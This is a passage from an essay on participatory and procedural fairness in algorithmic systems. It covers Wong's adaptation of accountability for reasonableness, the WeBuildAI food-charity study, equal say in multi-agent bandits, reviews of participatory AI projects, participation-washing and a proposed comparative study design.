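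Even a real appeal usually establishes only whether the bank applied its rules correctly to one applicant, so someone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair needs a say before the bank adopts them.

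## Giving those affected a part in building the system

When fairness metrics conflict, someone has to choose between them, and a lender's statisticians have no special authority to decide who should be worse off. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that AI policy documents offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness. On the participatory view, the people the system will govern should make this choice, and the system is fair only if they have shared in setting its rules.

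### Choosing a metric is a political decision

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that each fairness metric suits some people's interests better than others'. A judge who uses a tool such as COMPAS wants its high-risk labels to be right as often as possible. A defendant from a minority group worries more about being wrongly labeled high-risk. Other residents may care most about how many dangerous people the court releases. They disagree about what matters, so a better algorithm can't settle their dispute. Anti-discrimination law can't either, because it changes slowly and algorithms can sort people in new ways that the law doesn't cover.

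Wong then appeals to the all-affected principle, which holds that people whom a decision significantly affects should take part in it, directly or indirectly. One could object that democracies already provide indirect participation by leaving many political choices to legislators and officials. This objection is fair when a legislature has debated the metric, but much weaker when a private company chose it and no elected body considered it.

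Including people doesn't make them agree, so Wong borrows a procedure from health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed it in the 1990s for insurers and health services, which can't pay for every treatment and have no agreed way to rank patients' claims. They asked when a patient who is refused treatment would have good reason to accept the refusal as fair. Their approach, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions, which Wong adapts to fairness metrics:

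- Publicity: the organisation publishes its choice of metric and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language how the choice will affect each group, and that using the system is illegitimate if it fails to do so.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they wanted terms that everyone could justify to one another. Consulting a broad range of affected people is a way to test this.
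- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the choice, and the organisation can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Regulation: public regulation ensures that the organisation meets the other conditions.

Suppose a court adopts a tool whose high-risk label is right equally often for every group. The court would have to announce this and state how many harmless defendants in each group would probably get the label. It would also have to give reasons that those defendants could recognise as relevant, and reconsider its choice if a better tool appeared. Publishing all this may not be enough. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency can leave the public dependent on experts, despite its promise to empower people.

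The relevance condition is the hardest to apply, because Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". Wong favours a stricter version by Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. When every option will leave somebody worse off, they should choose the one that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. For example, suppose residents rate one metric 9 out of 10 and defendants rate it 2, while both groups rate another metric 5. Under Badano's version, decision-makers should choose the second metric despite its lower total, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 2.

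Wong also thinks people must exchange reasons, and criticises Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' surveys for merely adding up preferences. A survey can show that most people oppose using a defendant's age, but respondents don't have to answer a defendant's objection or listen to a victim's. Discussion favours people who argue well, though, and Wong acknowledges that it could exclude views that people express in other ways, such as by telling stories.

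### Agreed reasons can have unexpected effects

Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, argues that the relevance condition needs to be amended because it overlooks proxies. An earlier American policy on kidney transplants aimed to get the most quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, weighted by health) from each organ. A kidney lasts longer if its tissue matches the patient's, so the policy favoured good matches. Most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour got fewer transplants. Fair-minded people could have agreed that race was irrelevant and tissue matching relevant, so the policy would have met the condition.

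Heinrichs would therefore require decision-makers to measure the effects of their criteria on different groups before settling on them. Even software that shouldn't make the decision can help with this. NarxCare, an American system for detecting the misuse of prescription drugs, treated seeing several doctors, travelling a long way or paying in cash as suspicious. Researchers later found that this counted disproportionately against women, people of colour, rural residents and people with poor insurance. Heinrichs suggests that running such a system on past records, without acting on the results, could have revealed who faces the greatest obstacles to getting medicine. Wong already wanted organisations to explain these effects to the public, but Heinrichs points out that someone has to identify them first.

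The amendment is sensible, since people can hardly consent to a criterion if they don't know what it does. But it gives no guidance on how to use the measurements. A later transplant policy gave less weight to tissue matching, which brought more kidneys to people of colour but lost some life-years. Someone still had to decide whether the gain justified the loss. Heinrichs also reports Alex Friedman's objection that people who agree on which reasons are relevant may disagree just as much about their weight. If they still disagree after discussion, the group needs some method of combining their views.

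### Turning people's views into an algorithm

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues built such a method and tried it with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations had been getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance the recipients' needs against the volunteers' driving time.

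The method has four steps:

1. Choose the features. The researchers had already interviewed people involved with the charity about fair allocation. From the factors that came up most often and had reliable data, they picked eight: travel time, the number of clients an organisation serves, its clients' access to food, local income, local poverty, the time since its last donation, its recent total, and the type of food.
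2. Build a model of each participant. Participants see two possible recipients at a time and choose one, and the software learns how much weight they give each feature. They can also write an explicit rule that awards points for each feature. They then see how both models work and choose the one that represents them better.
3. Let the models vote. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings.
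4. Explain the result. The dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations, the features that stand out for each, its score and how each group of participants ranked it. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

In the learned models, a recipient's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a volunteer's learned weights are −1 for travel time and 2 for poverty, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.1 scores −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. A more distant one with values of 0.6 and 0.7 scores −0.6 + 1.4 = 0.8, so the volunteer's model ranks it higher. Training allows for some randomness in people's answers, because they don't always choose consistently.

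Borda count combines the models' rankings. If there are *m* options, a voter's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, their second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. In Lee and colleagues' two-voter example, voter 1 ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, and voter 2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Option *b* wins because it is one voter's favourite and the other's second choice, while *a* is one voter's favourite and the other's last choice. The Borda count therefore favours compromise, but it doesn't measure how strongly voters prefer one option to the next.

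### Did the food go to the right places?

The study lasted a year and had 23 participants: three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. One couple took part together and counted as one participant. Fifteen participants completed every individual session, and the other eight dropped out after one or two because their schedules or jobs changed.

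Lee and colleagues then ran the participants' algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
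| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The typical driving distance fell slightly, although the charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives. One reason may be that distance was among the three most important factors for every group of participants.

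These results show that the algorithm could improve on the dispatchers' decisions, at least in simulation. The simulation took account of opening hours and the types of food each organisation could handle, but a real dispatcher may have chosen a distant pantry because a closer one had turned the food down. The results are much weaker evidence for the value of participation. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32, so food can be distributed more evenly without a year of meetings. Unlike the participants' algorithm, random choice didn't favour poorer areas, but a programmer working alone could have written a rule that did. Lee and colleagues didn't compare their algorithm with one that experts or employees had designed without the other participants.

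The evidence about perceptions is more favourable. Every participant said that the charity's concern for fairness and its inclusion of different groups made them trust the algorithm more and consider it fairer. One volunteer contrasted it with an algorithm that the charity might have written "in a closed bubble". Eight participants came to see the charity more positively or sympathetically, in some cases because they had discovered how hard the decisions were. The employees had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied widely. The employees also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations.

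Participation can also reduce trust. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and was disappointed to find that the employees' models gave these factors little weight. She still called the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less. Her loss of trust seems to be a good feature of the process, since she had learned something true. The other reactions call for some caution because all the participants had volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the interviewers had helped to build the system. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

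No clients, the people who eat the food, took part in the study, so those with the most at stake had no vote on which of the charity's recipients should come first. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know where the food comes from or how the service works, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from the recipient organisations were supposed to represent the clients' interests. Every participant was white except one, who was Asian, and of the 16 who answered questions about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients and members of minorities in later work.

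### A formal definition of equal say

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defines equal say mathematically. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), someone repeatedly picks from several options without knowing each one's average reward, and learns from the results. In the multi-agent version, every pick gives each agent a reward, though the rewards may differ. For instance, three colleagues might eat lunch together every day at one of two restaurants. Two of them get a reward of 1 from restaurant A and 0 from B, and the third gets 0 from A and 1 from B.

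A policy gives each option a probability. With *N* agents, the policy is procedurally fair if the probability can be split into *N* equal shares, one per agent, so that each share goes only to that agent's favourite option or options. In the lunch example, each colleague controls a third of the probability, so the fair policy chooses A two thirds of the time.

| Policy | Chance of A | Average payoff, first two colleagues | Average payoff, third colleague | Total |
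|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 2/3 each | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Highest total | 1 | 1 each | 0 | 2 |
| Most equal | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 | 3/2 |

A policy's score is the amount of probability that fits these shares. The most equal policy scores 5/6. The first two colleagues together want to put two thirds of the probability on restaurant A, but the policy gives it only half. That half plus the third colleague's third makes 5/6.

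Equal say guarantees each agent at least 1/*N* of the highest average payoff that agent could get. If agents have several favourites, more than one policy may qualify, and Caiata and colleagues choose the one with the highest product of the agents' chances of getting a favourite. They prove that no group could then use its proportional share of the probability to improve one member's chance without reducing another member's. Their method for learning the policy tries options at random, but less and less often, until it can tell which ones each agent likes best. The number of rounds in which it misjudges these favourites grows more slowly than the total number of rounds.

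In the lunch example, equal say conflicts with both the highest total and equal payoffs, and Caiata and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of agents. They found that equal say reduced the total and equality only slightly on average. In 7,776 simulated problems, it achieved 97% of the highest possible total and scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality. Policies that maximised the total scored 0.78 for equal say, and policies that made payoffs as equal as possible scored 0.67. With 50 real people's rankings of four options, equal say reached 90% of the highest total.

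These averages understate how much equal say can reduce equality and total payoff. The equality score can be high even when payoffs are quite unequal. By the same formula, the equal-say lunch policy scores 0.93, although two colleagues get twice as much as the third. The loss in total payoff can also be large. In one of Caiata and colleagues' examples, the first agent gets 1 from option A and 0.99 from option B, while the second gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Always choosing B gives them 0.99 and 1. Equal say means choosing each option half the time, which gives them 0.995 and 0.5, so the first agent gains 0.005 and the second loses 0.5.

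Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they consider representation valuable in itself and think a good second choice can't replace it. That is hard to believe in this case, since most people in the first agent's position would happily agree to B. The definition rules this out because an agent's share can go only to a favourite. The Borda count is better at finding compromises. In Lee and colleagues' example, *b* always wins under the Borda count, whereas *a* would win half the time under equal say, although voter 2 ranks it last.

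It is also doubtful that the agents have a say, because they never state a view and the algorithm infers what they want from their payoffs. This may be good enough for choosing lunch, but what benefits a person isn't always what she thinks is fair. Some of the food charity's volunteers, for example, gave as much weight to the recipients' needs as to their own driving time.

### Who is affected, and how much should they count?

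The all-affected principle doesn't define who is affected. Deciding this also affects people, and the group can't vote on its own membership before it exists. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A lender's rules affect its applicants, the savers whose money it lends, and the people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Wong leaves open whether non-citizens should have a say. Someone has to draw up the first list of affected people, as the researchers did in Pittsburgh, and the best safeguard may be to let people missing from it ask to join later.

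The next problem is how much each person's view should count. All but one of the participants in Pittsburgh thought the groups should have different weights. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members, which gave each employee about 15 votes out of 100, each person from a recipient organisation about 3 and each donor fewer than 2.

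The participants gave the employees more weight because they run the service and know most about it. But weighting people by knowledge can give the most power to those who already had it. If the weights had reflected what people stood to lose, the absent clients would have come first. No weighting is neutral. Even with equal votes, the result would depend on how many people the organisers had invited from each group. It helps that the participants chose the weights themselves. An organisation could also apply Heinrichs's advice to the voting rule by rerunning the votes with different weights and publishing which recipients gain or lose.

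### Can a majority vote in an unfair rule?

A voting method can restrain a majority, but a large enough majority can still win. Suppose three people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and two others rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Most people's first choice is *a*, but the Borda count gives it 6 points and *b* 7, so *b* wins as the compromise. If one of the two switches to the majority's ranking, *a* wins by 8 points to 6. If *a* is a rule that denies food to the remaining person's neighbourhood, it is unfair even though the vote was orderly.

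Equal say protects the outvoted person a little more, because it gives their preferred rule a one-in-five chance of being chosen. The other four would still impose their rule 80% of the time. Equal say also protects people who want unfair rules. If four people wanted a fair rule and one wanted to exclude a neighbourhood, the neighbourhood would go without food a fifth of the time.

Lee and colleagues suggest using public reason, meaning principles that everyone could be expected to accept, to limit what participants can vote for. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) had proposed the same ideal as a standard for how organisations justify automated decisions. Lee and colleagues had already set a limit of their own by keeping the type and address of recipient organisations out of the comparisons, because these might have suggested the clients' race, sex or age and biased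 the answers. This was probably wise, but the researchers made that decision rather than the participants. Friedman's criticism of Daniels and Sabin applies here too, because people also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that developers have to listen to the people a system affects in order to treat them as equals and avoid dominating them, not only because participation improves systems. On their account, the procedure must be fair and its outcome must also fit with good relations between people. This limits what participants may decide, since a majority vote to exclude a minority, for example, would defeat the purpose of giving people a say.

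All these replies require giving up the claim that participation makes any result fair. They leave the more modest and more plausible claim that, within limits set by people's rights, those affected should decide how to balance legitimate aims such as shorter drives and feeding poorer areas.

### Does a model of a person speak for that person?

WeBuildAI gives votes to imperfect models of people. Lee and colleagues tested them against 14 participants' answers to 50 new comparisons each. On average, the learned models matched 83% of the participants' answers, and the explicit rules matched 78%. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of her answers, little better than chance, although her explicit rule matched 80%.

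A mismatch doesn't always mean the model is wrong, since some participants noticed that they had answered inconsistently. It can also be unclear which answers express a person's real view. One of the charity's employees thought about daily operations when she compared pairs of recipients and gave most weight to travel time, but she favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule. She chose the learned model because it reflected what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation chose his rule, although it matched only 76% of his answers and his learned model matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case reactions.

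If a volunteer hears a good argument for favouring small pantries, her model's votes also won't change until she retrains it. The final algorithm even included models of the eight people who had dropped out, all before the session where participants chose between a learned model and a rule. This falls far short of the exchange of reasons that Wong wants, although participants did discuss one another's models at a workshop.

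One argument for using the models is that nobody could assemble 23 people to vote on every carload of bread. It may be best to think of a model as standing instructions, like those a shareholder gives to someone voting on her behalf. Such instructions carry her authority only if she understands them and can change or withdraw them. Meeting those conditions was feasible in Pittsburgh, where the models used eight features and participants could see each feature's weight on a graph. With hundreds of features, as in a credit model, people might have to approve a model of their own views that they couldn't understand.

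## What participatory projects have achieved

The food charity in Pittsburgh is one of many organisations that have involved outsiders in building or governing an AI system. A project like this may show that people took part, that they felt the process was fair, that they changed the system, or that the system's results became fairer. One of these doesn't guarantee the others. A council could hold ten well-attended meetings about its benefits software and satisfy everyone who came without changing the software. Residents could also change the software for the worse. There is plenty of evidence that people take part and some that they change systems, but very little that the results become fairer.

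### Who takes part, and when

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory projects across 36 countries. Mushkani started from an existing list of 95 and added others by searching for terms such as "co-design", following links from known organisations and checking public registers of algorithms. A project qualified only if public documents described a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about the system. User testing alone wasn't enough. The table shows the stages of a system's development at which people took part, and many projects involved them at more than one.

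| Stage | Projects (of 131) |
|---|---|
| Deciding what problem to solve | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participants seldom work on the model itself, but that may matter less than it seems. The American health tool went wrong when its designers chose to predict costs, and patients can object to that choice without training in statistics.

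Other reviews found that participation came later in development. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues, which found that most participation came after developers had made the main design decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 projects and found that people mostly helped to create data or to deploy and monitor a system. The reviews probably disagree because they cover different projects, and Mushkani's includes many public bodies and policy initiatives.

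Mushkani's entry rule excludes projects in which participants had no documented influence, and so also makes participation look more powerful than it usually is. Of the 131 projects, 39 are community-led and only 6 are public consultations. In a 2023 review, Corbett and colleagues used the "ladder" that Sherry Arnstein proposed in 1969, which runs from manipulating citizens at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They found that most of the recent projects they reviewed informed or consulted people but did not share control with them.

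Mushkani warns that the map is not a complete count of projects. The searches were mainly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. Mushkani graded entries on how well public documents support them, giving 98 projects the highest grade and 25 the lowest, and marked 61 as needing caution or further review. However, a project's own website may exaggerate how much influence participants had. Mushkani does not describe collecting any information on whether a system's decisions became fairer.

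In *Just public algorithms*, Pallett, Price and colleagues mapped 77 cases in which the British public engaged with algorithms in public services between 2013 and 2020. They argue that research on participation should consider activism and everyday behaviour as well as organised events. In many of these cases, people expected benefits from the technology, but they also raised most of the worries found in academic work, including that adopting an algorithm can rule out other ways of providing a service. For example, an agency that asks residents how to improve its fraud software may never ask whether they would prefer more caseworkers. Pallett and colleagues criticise researchers for concentrating on running good events and paying too little attention to whether institutions change afterwards.

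The people who take part are often not the people the system makes decisions about. Kim and colleagues found that projects tended to recruit people who label data or a system's users, such as the staff who would act on its recommendations. Researchers usually made the first contact, often through an organisation. The five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed all relied heavily on personal networks. One warned that this means "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Another had left out a relevant group because the extra approvals and planning could have added years to the study, and later regretted it. Recruiting through contacts is understandable when time and money are short, but it will tend to miss people who have no organisation to speak for them.

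### What people choose when they set the criteria

Some researchers have let lay people make the choices experts usually make. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 30 people with no training in AI assessed a model that rated applicants' credit. In individual sessions lasting nearly two hours, they chose the features on which to check the model for unfairness, picked a metric for each feature, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. They could use any of eight standard metrics or invent their own. The table compares the choices of the 26 people in the main analysis with common expert practice.

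| | Common expert practice | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Features checked | Sex, age and foreign-worker status | Six on average; 19 of the 20 available features chosen by someone |
| Metrics | Often demographic parity; usually the same metric for every feature | Most often counterfactual fairness; 20 of 26 people used more than one metric; nobody chose demographic parity |
| Largest acceptable gap | 10% or 20% | About 3–6% on average for common choices |

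The researchers told participants that counterfactual fairness requires a person to get the same decision if one feature changes and everything else stays the same. Participants often chose it for features they considered irrelevant, such as age or whether an applicant had a registered telephone. Fifteen participants wanted to check for unfairness involving telephones, which no discrimination law mentions. In 28 of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, participants defined their own metric, usually by combining standard ones.

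The contrast with experts is less certain than it looks in the table, because Luo and colleagues took the expert column from earlier research and didn't ask any experts to do the same task. An expert with two free hours and no product to deliver might also have checked six features.

The strict limits may also be harder to apply than participants realised. Suppose a lender's records include 50 women and 100 men who would repay, and in the long run its model approves 80% of such people of either sex. By chance alone, the gap between the two approval rates would have a standard deviation of

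√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/50 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. A limit of 5 points would fail this model more than 40% of the time, although it treats men and women equally. The participants were looking at results for only 200 people. Their limits are still useful as a statement of how much unfairness they would tolerate, but a lender would need far more records to test whether it had met them.

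Luo and colleagues excluded four people from the main analysis because those four judged the model by whether it used information relevant to repayment, not by its outcomes. Two of them said that everyone should go through the same process. The exclusion was reasonable for a study of outcome fairness, but it removed some of the people who cared most about procedure.

A follow-up allowed for both views. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to describe in their own words what would make a credit model fair, and then helped them to turn their ideas into rules that a computer could check. They produced 47 criteria:

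- 18 restricted which features the model used or how much weight it gave them.
- 15 applied a standard outcome metric.
- 8 combined several standard outcome metrics.
- 6 were new outcome metrics.

One participant wanted credit history to outweigh everything else, savings to count, and sex and age to have no weight. Another was content for the model to receive information about sex, as long as applicants who differed only in sex got the same prediction. Eight people set criteria for both process and outcomes. Of the 15 criteria that used a standard metric, 13 concerned features the law doesn't protect, such as having an unskilled job.

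None of the criteria described in the study gives applicants a right to reasons or an appeal. This may reflect the software's design more than the participants' views, because its tools for procedural rules mostly concerned features and their weights. Most participants in the two studies were fairly young, and 29 of the 30 people in the earlier one had a degree. No lender was using the model participants judged, so these studies show what people would ask for, but not whether a system that met their demands would be fairer.

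Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, worked with Kiva, a non-profit that could act on the findings. Kiva's website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its software recommends loans to lenders, which affects who gets funded. In three workshops, nine Kiva employees discussed how to tell whether the recommendations were fair.

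The Kiva employees disagreed about how far the site should steer lenders. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" and preferred to give lenders better search tools. The employees also worried that a large picture of a smiling face may attract money for reasons unrelated to need. Experts who check only whether each group of borrowers gets its share of the money would miss most of these questions.

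When the employees had to pick indicators, they most often chose how many lenders keep using the site and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly fully funded. One employee reasoned that returning lenders would eventually help more borrowers. That is plausible, but more lenders could return while the same kinds of borrowers were still overlooked. No borrowers took part in the workshops. The researchers chose employees because employees will decide what Kiva changes. This makes the indicators more likely to be used but less likely to reflect what borrowers think is fair. The next step is a dashboard for tracking the indicators, so it is too early to know whether the workshops will change which loans lenders see.

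### Whether participants change the system

In the early years of this work, participants had little influence at commercial AI labs. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees most often mentioned consultation, generally with specialists rather than the public. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

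Interviewees said participation was expensive and nobody was clearly responsible for it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, and some feared giving away commercial secrets. The maps of participatory projects may therefore miss company work, including any that succeeded. But most of these interviewees already had an interest in participation, and if even they could describe few examples, there probably weren't many.

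Systems built in academic projects often don't last. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said non-profits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Some non-profits had changed how they collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. In another case, the collaboration broke down just before launch, although the head of the non-profit had been enthusiastic at the start. The non-profits sometimes benefited in other ways, such as getting funding or learning to keep better records. These benefits are worthwhile, but they don't make automated decisions fairer.

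Participants have had more control when they owned something that developers needed. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. Companies could have used the recordings to build speech software, but the community refused to share them and drew up rules to keep control. It insisted that Māori people should build any technology that used the data and benefit directly from it. In another project, more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles, and produced 46 benchmarks for testing translation systems. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still profit from the results of this project without helping the speakers.

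These projects are good examples of people directing the development of technology, but translation software doesn't decide who gets a loan or a job. Sharing control is also easier when the participants broadly want the same thing, and a lender's applicants and savers may not.

People have also stopped systems without being invited to take part. When school exams were cancelled during the pandemic in 2020, the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set A-level grades. It relied partly on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade. Pupils protested, and within days the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments where these were higher. The Houston teachers who objected to their secret scores got their concession by suing. Protest and litigation can achieve changes that a consultation might not,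 but usually only after the system has harmed someone.

### Whether the results become fairer

Very few participatory projects have measured what they achieved. Lee and colleagues report a fairer distribution of food in Pittsburgh, but they had no algorithm designed by experts alone to compare theirs with.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. They trained one language model on the public's principles and another on principles from the developer, Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age, disability and religion, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

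This is the best evidence that public input can improve a measured result, because the second model shows what the developer would have done without it. But the experiment compared only two sets of principles. If the public's list happened to emphasize avoiding stereotypes more, a developer could have achieved the same improvement by writing a similar list itself. The test also measured bias in a chatbot's answers, which may be a poor guide to the effects of letting the public set rules for lending or bail.

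Birhane and colleagues argue that the benefits of participation are hard to measure because many of them, such as confidence, knowledge and social ties, are gradual and intangible. A simple comparison of costs and benefits can therefore miss these benefits and make participation look wasteful. This is a fair defence of participation as a way of strengthening communities, but a weaker defence of the claim that it makes decisions fairer, because a lender or a court can count its mistakes and see whom they affect.

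### Participation-washing

Critics fear that organisations will use participation to make unfair systems look legitimate, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". According to Elmqvist and colleagues, Sloane's team distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data contribute work, often without recognition. People who attend a workshop may be consulted but have no power over what happens next. Participation brings justice only if it involves long-term relationships and gives communities power over decisions, according to the summary in Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power*.

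Birhane and colleagues point out that British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and customs, which gave colonial power an appearance of local participation. An interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study described a modern version of this danger, in which a company declares itself fair because "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine".

Evidence that participants feel fairly treated, as those in Pittsburgh did, can't rule this out. In Lind and colleagues' experiment on work targets, even comments that came too late to affect the decision raised fairness ratings. A company could therefore win approval by listening to people after it had made its decision. Researchers also know little about how a participatory process looks to people who didn't take part, who are usually most of those affected.

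Birhane and colleagues add that even sincere participation can't replace democratic government. A company that sells bail software might convene an excellent panel of residents, but the panel would have no authority to decide when the state may jail someone. They also distinguish participation from inclusion, since a person can belong to a group and never get to speak or vote.

Supporters can accept most of this. Data & Society maintains that participatory methods can still help anticipate and prevent harm, particularly when developers are a narrow elite who know little about the people their systems could hurt. Elmqvist and colleagues cite Young and colleagues' argument that participation needs the kind of infrastructure investment that allowed commercial AI to grow. On this view, weak results so far may be due more to small budgets than to participation itself.

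Sloane and colleagues' criticism also supports giving participants more power rather than leaving them out. But supporters could then dismiss any disappointing project as not having been real participation. To avoid this, an organisation should state at the start which decisions participants control, and record what they asked for and what it changed in response. Mushkani similarly proposes that public records cover, at a minimum, who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their views became decisions. Such records would expose most participation-washing, because they would show when an organisation had changed nothing.

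### A better test

To find out whether participation makes systems fairer, researchers would have to compare similar systems built with and without it. Suppose several cities each want software to decide which families get housing help first. Researchers could pair cities with similar populations and housing shortages, then randomly choose one city in each pair to use participation. In that city, a panel of applicants, tenants and caseworkers would decide what the software predicts, which features it uses and how it balances competing aims. In the other, experts would make these decisions with the same data, budget and deadline.

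If the panels did better, it might be because they had power or because they supplied useful information. A third group of cities could help separate these explanations. Experts there would read a detailed survey of what local people wanted but would make every decision themselves. If their systems turned out as fair as the panels', the benefit would come from knowing people's views, and a good survey might be enough. If the panels still did better, the case for giving people control would be stronger.

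The researchers should measure the process and the outcomes separately. For the process, they could check whether the finished software followed the panel's decisions, and ask families outside the panel whether they thought the procedure was fair. For outcomes, they could compare how often each system overlooked families in urgent need, how those mistakes were distributed across groups, and how many appeals succeeded. They would need to follow the systems for several years, because so many projects end when the researchers leave.

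The study would have to cover many cities, because each city's system counts as one observation however many people attend meetings. If participation made no difference, either city in a pair would be equally likely to have the fairer system. Even if the participatory city won every time, it would take six pairs to make chance an unlikely explanation, since the probability of the same type of city winning all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If participation produced the fairer system in 70% of pairs, researchers would need about 50 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

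Few funders would pay for 100 cities to build new software. A cheaper study could use one city's past records. Fifty panels of residents and fifty teams of experts, working separately, could each write a rule for allocating the same housing, and researchers could apply every rule to the same families. This would provide the comparison missing in Pittsburgh, though it would not show how the systems work in practice or whether they last.

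The study would also need a measure of fairness, and whichever group chose it, the panels or the experts, would give its own systems an advantage. The researchers should therefore ask both groups for their criteria before the work begins and report the results on all of them. If the panels' systems scored better only on the panels' criteria, supporters could say that participation had given people what they wanted, while critics could say that it had not made the system fairer.

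## Whether outcomes should come first, and whether fair processes deliver them

Critics who judge a participatory project by its decisions assume that a system's results determine whether it is fair. This assumption fits consequentialism, the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best consequences. Consequentialists can still value appeals and explanations, because a bank that offers them may make fewer mistakes. But they think the bank should use a different procedure if it would leave people better off.

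### The case for outcomes

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses the example of a tool that estimates patients' risk of diabetes. Suppose people in one ethnic group tend to develop the disease at a lower weight than everyone else. A tool that ignores race will underestimate their risk, and doctors who rely on it will miss cases they could have treated. Ignoring race harms a minority here, even though it sounds like a fair procedure. A consequentialist would treat such rules as rough guides and follow them only when they lead to good results.

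Consequentialists object to many group fairness metrics because satisfying them can lead to bad outcomes. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe simulations by Liu and colleagues (2018) of a lender that had to approve the same share of applicants in each group. The lender gave people in the disadvantaged group many loans they couldn't afford. In a substantial number of the simulations, the defaults harmed that group more than the extra access to credit helped it. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) criticises the whole field for relying on universal rules, and shows that a narrow focus on predictive parity can lead an organisation to allocate limited transport help badly.

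Rules that restrict causes also face a mathematical objection. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied two families of such rules. One limits how far race or sex may influence a decision, as in Castro's test of whether a law school would have treated an applicant the same if her race had been different. The other limits the disparities that decisions cause. They proved that both almost always lead to policies that everyone in a large class of people would consider worse.

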